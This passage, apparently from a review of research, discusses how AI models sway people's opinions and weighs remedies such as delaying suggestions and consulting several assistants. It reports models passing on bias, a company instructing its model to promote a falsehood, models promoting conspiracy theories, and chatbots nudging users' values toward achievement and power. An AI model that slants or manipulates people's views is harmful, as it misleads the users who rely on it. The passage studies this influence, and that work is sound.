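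Researchers don't seem to have directly tested whether it helps to delay suggestions until people have worked out their own view. Suggestions that appeared while people wrote about standardized testing had more effect than a list of arguments they read beforehand, so interrupting people less may help. But people who judged faces before seeing a biased AI's answers still learned its bias, and people who had already written out their political opinions often approved an AI version that sounded more extreme. So although a delay gives people an independent first answer to compare with their later one, it may not do much to protect the later one from the AI's influence.

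Armstrong and colleagues' own remedy is to have the AI aim at what people would have concluded without it. Carroll and colleagues object that this gives up any improvement the AI could have brought.

Consulting several assistants has not been tested directly either, and how well it works probably depends on why an assistant is slanted. If one company has instructed its model to promote a falsehood, checking with another company's model may reveal it. GPT-5.2, for example, mostly argued against the kind of conspiracy theories that three other companies' models would promote. But models from different companies can also share a bias. In the values experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards achievement and power by similar amounts. Someone who asked all three about a job offer might take their agreement as confirmation, when a friend with different priorities would have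 been more useful.
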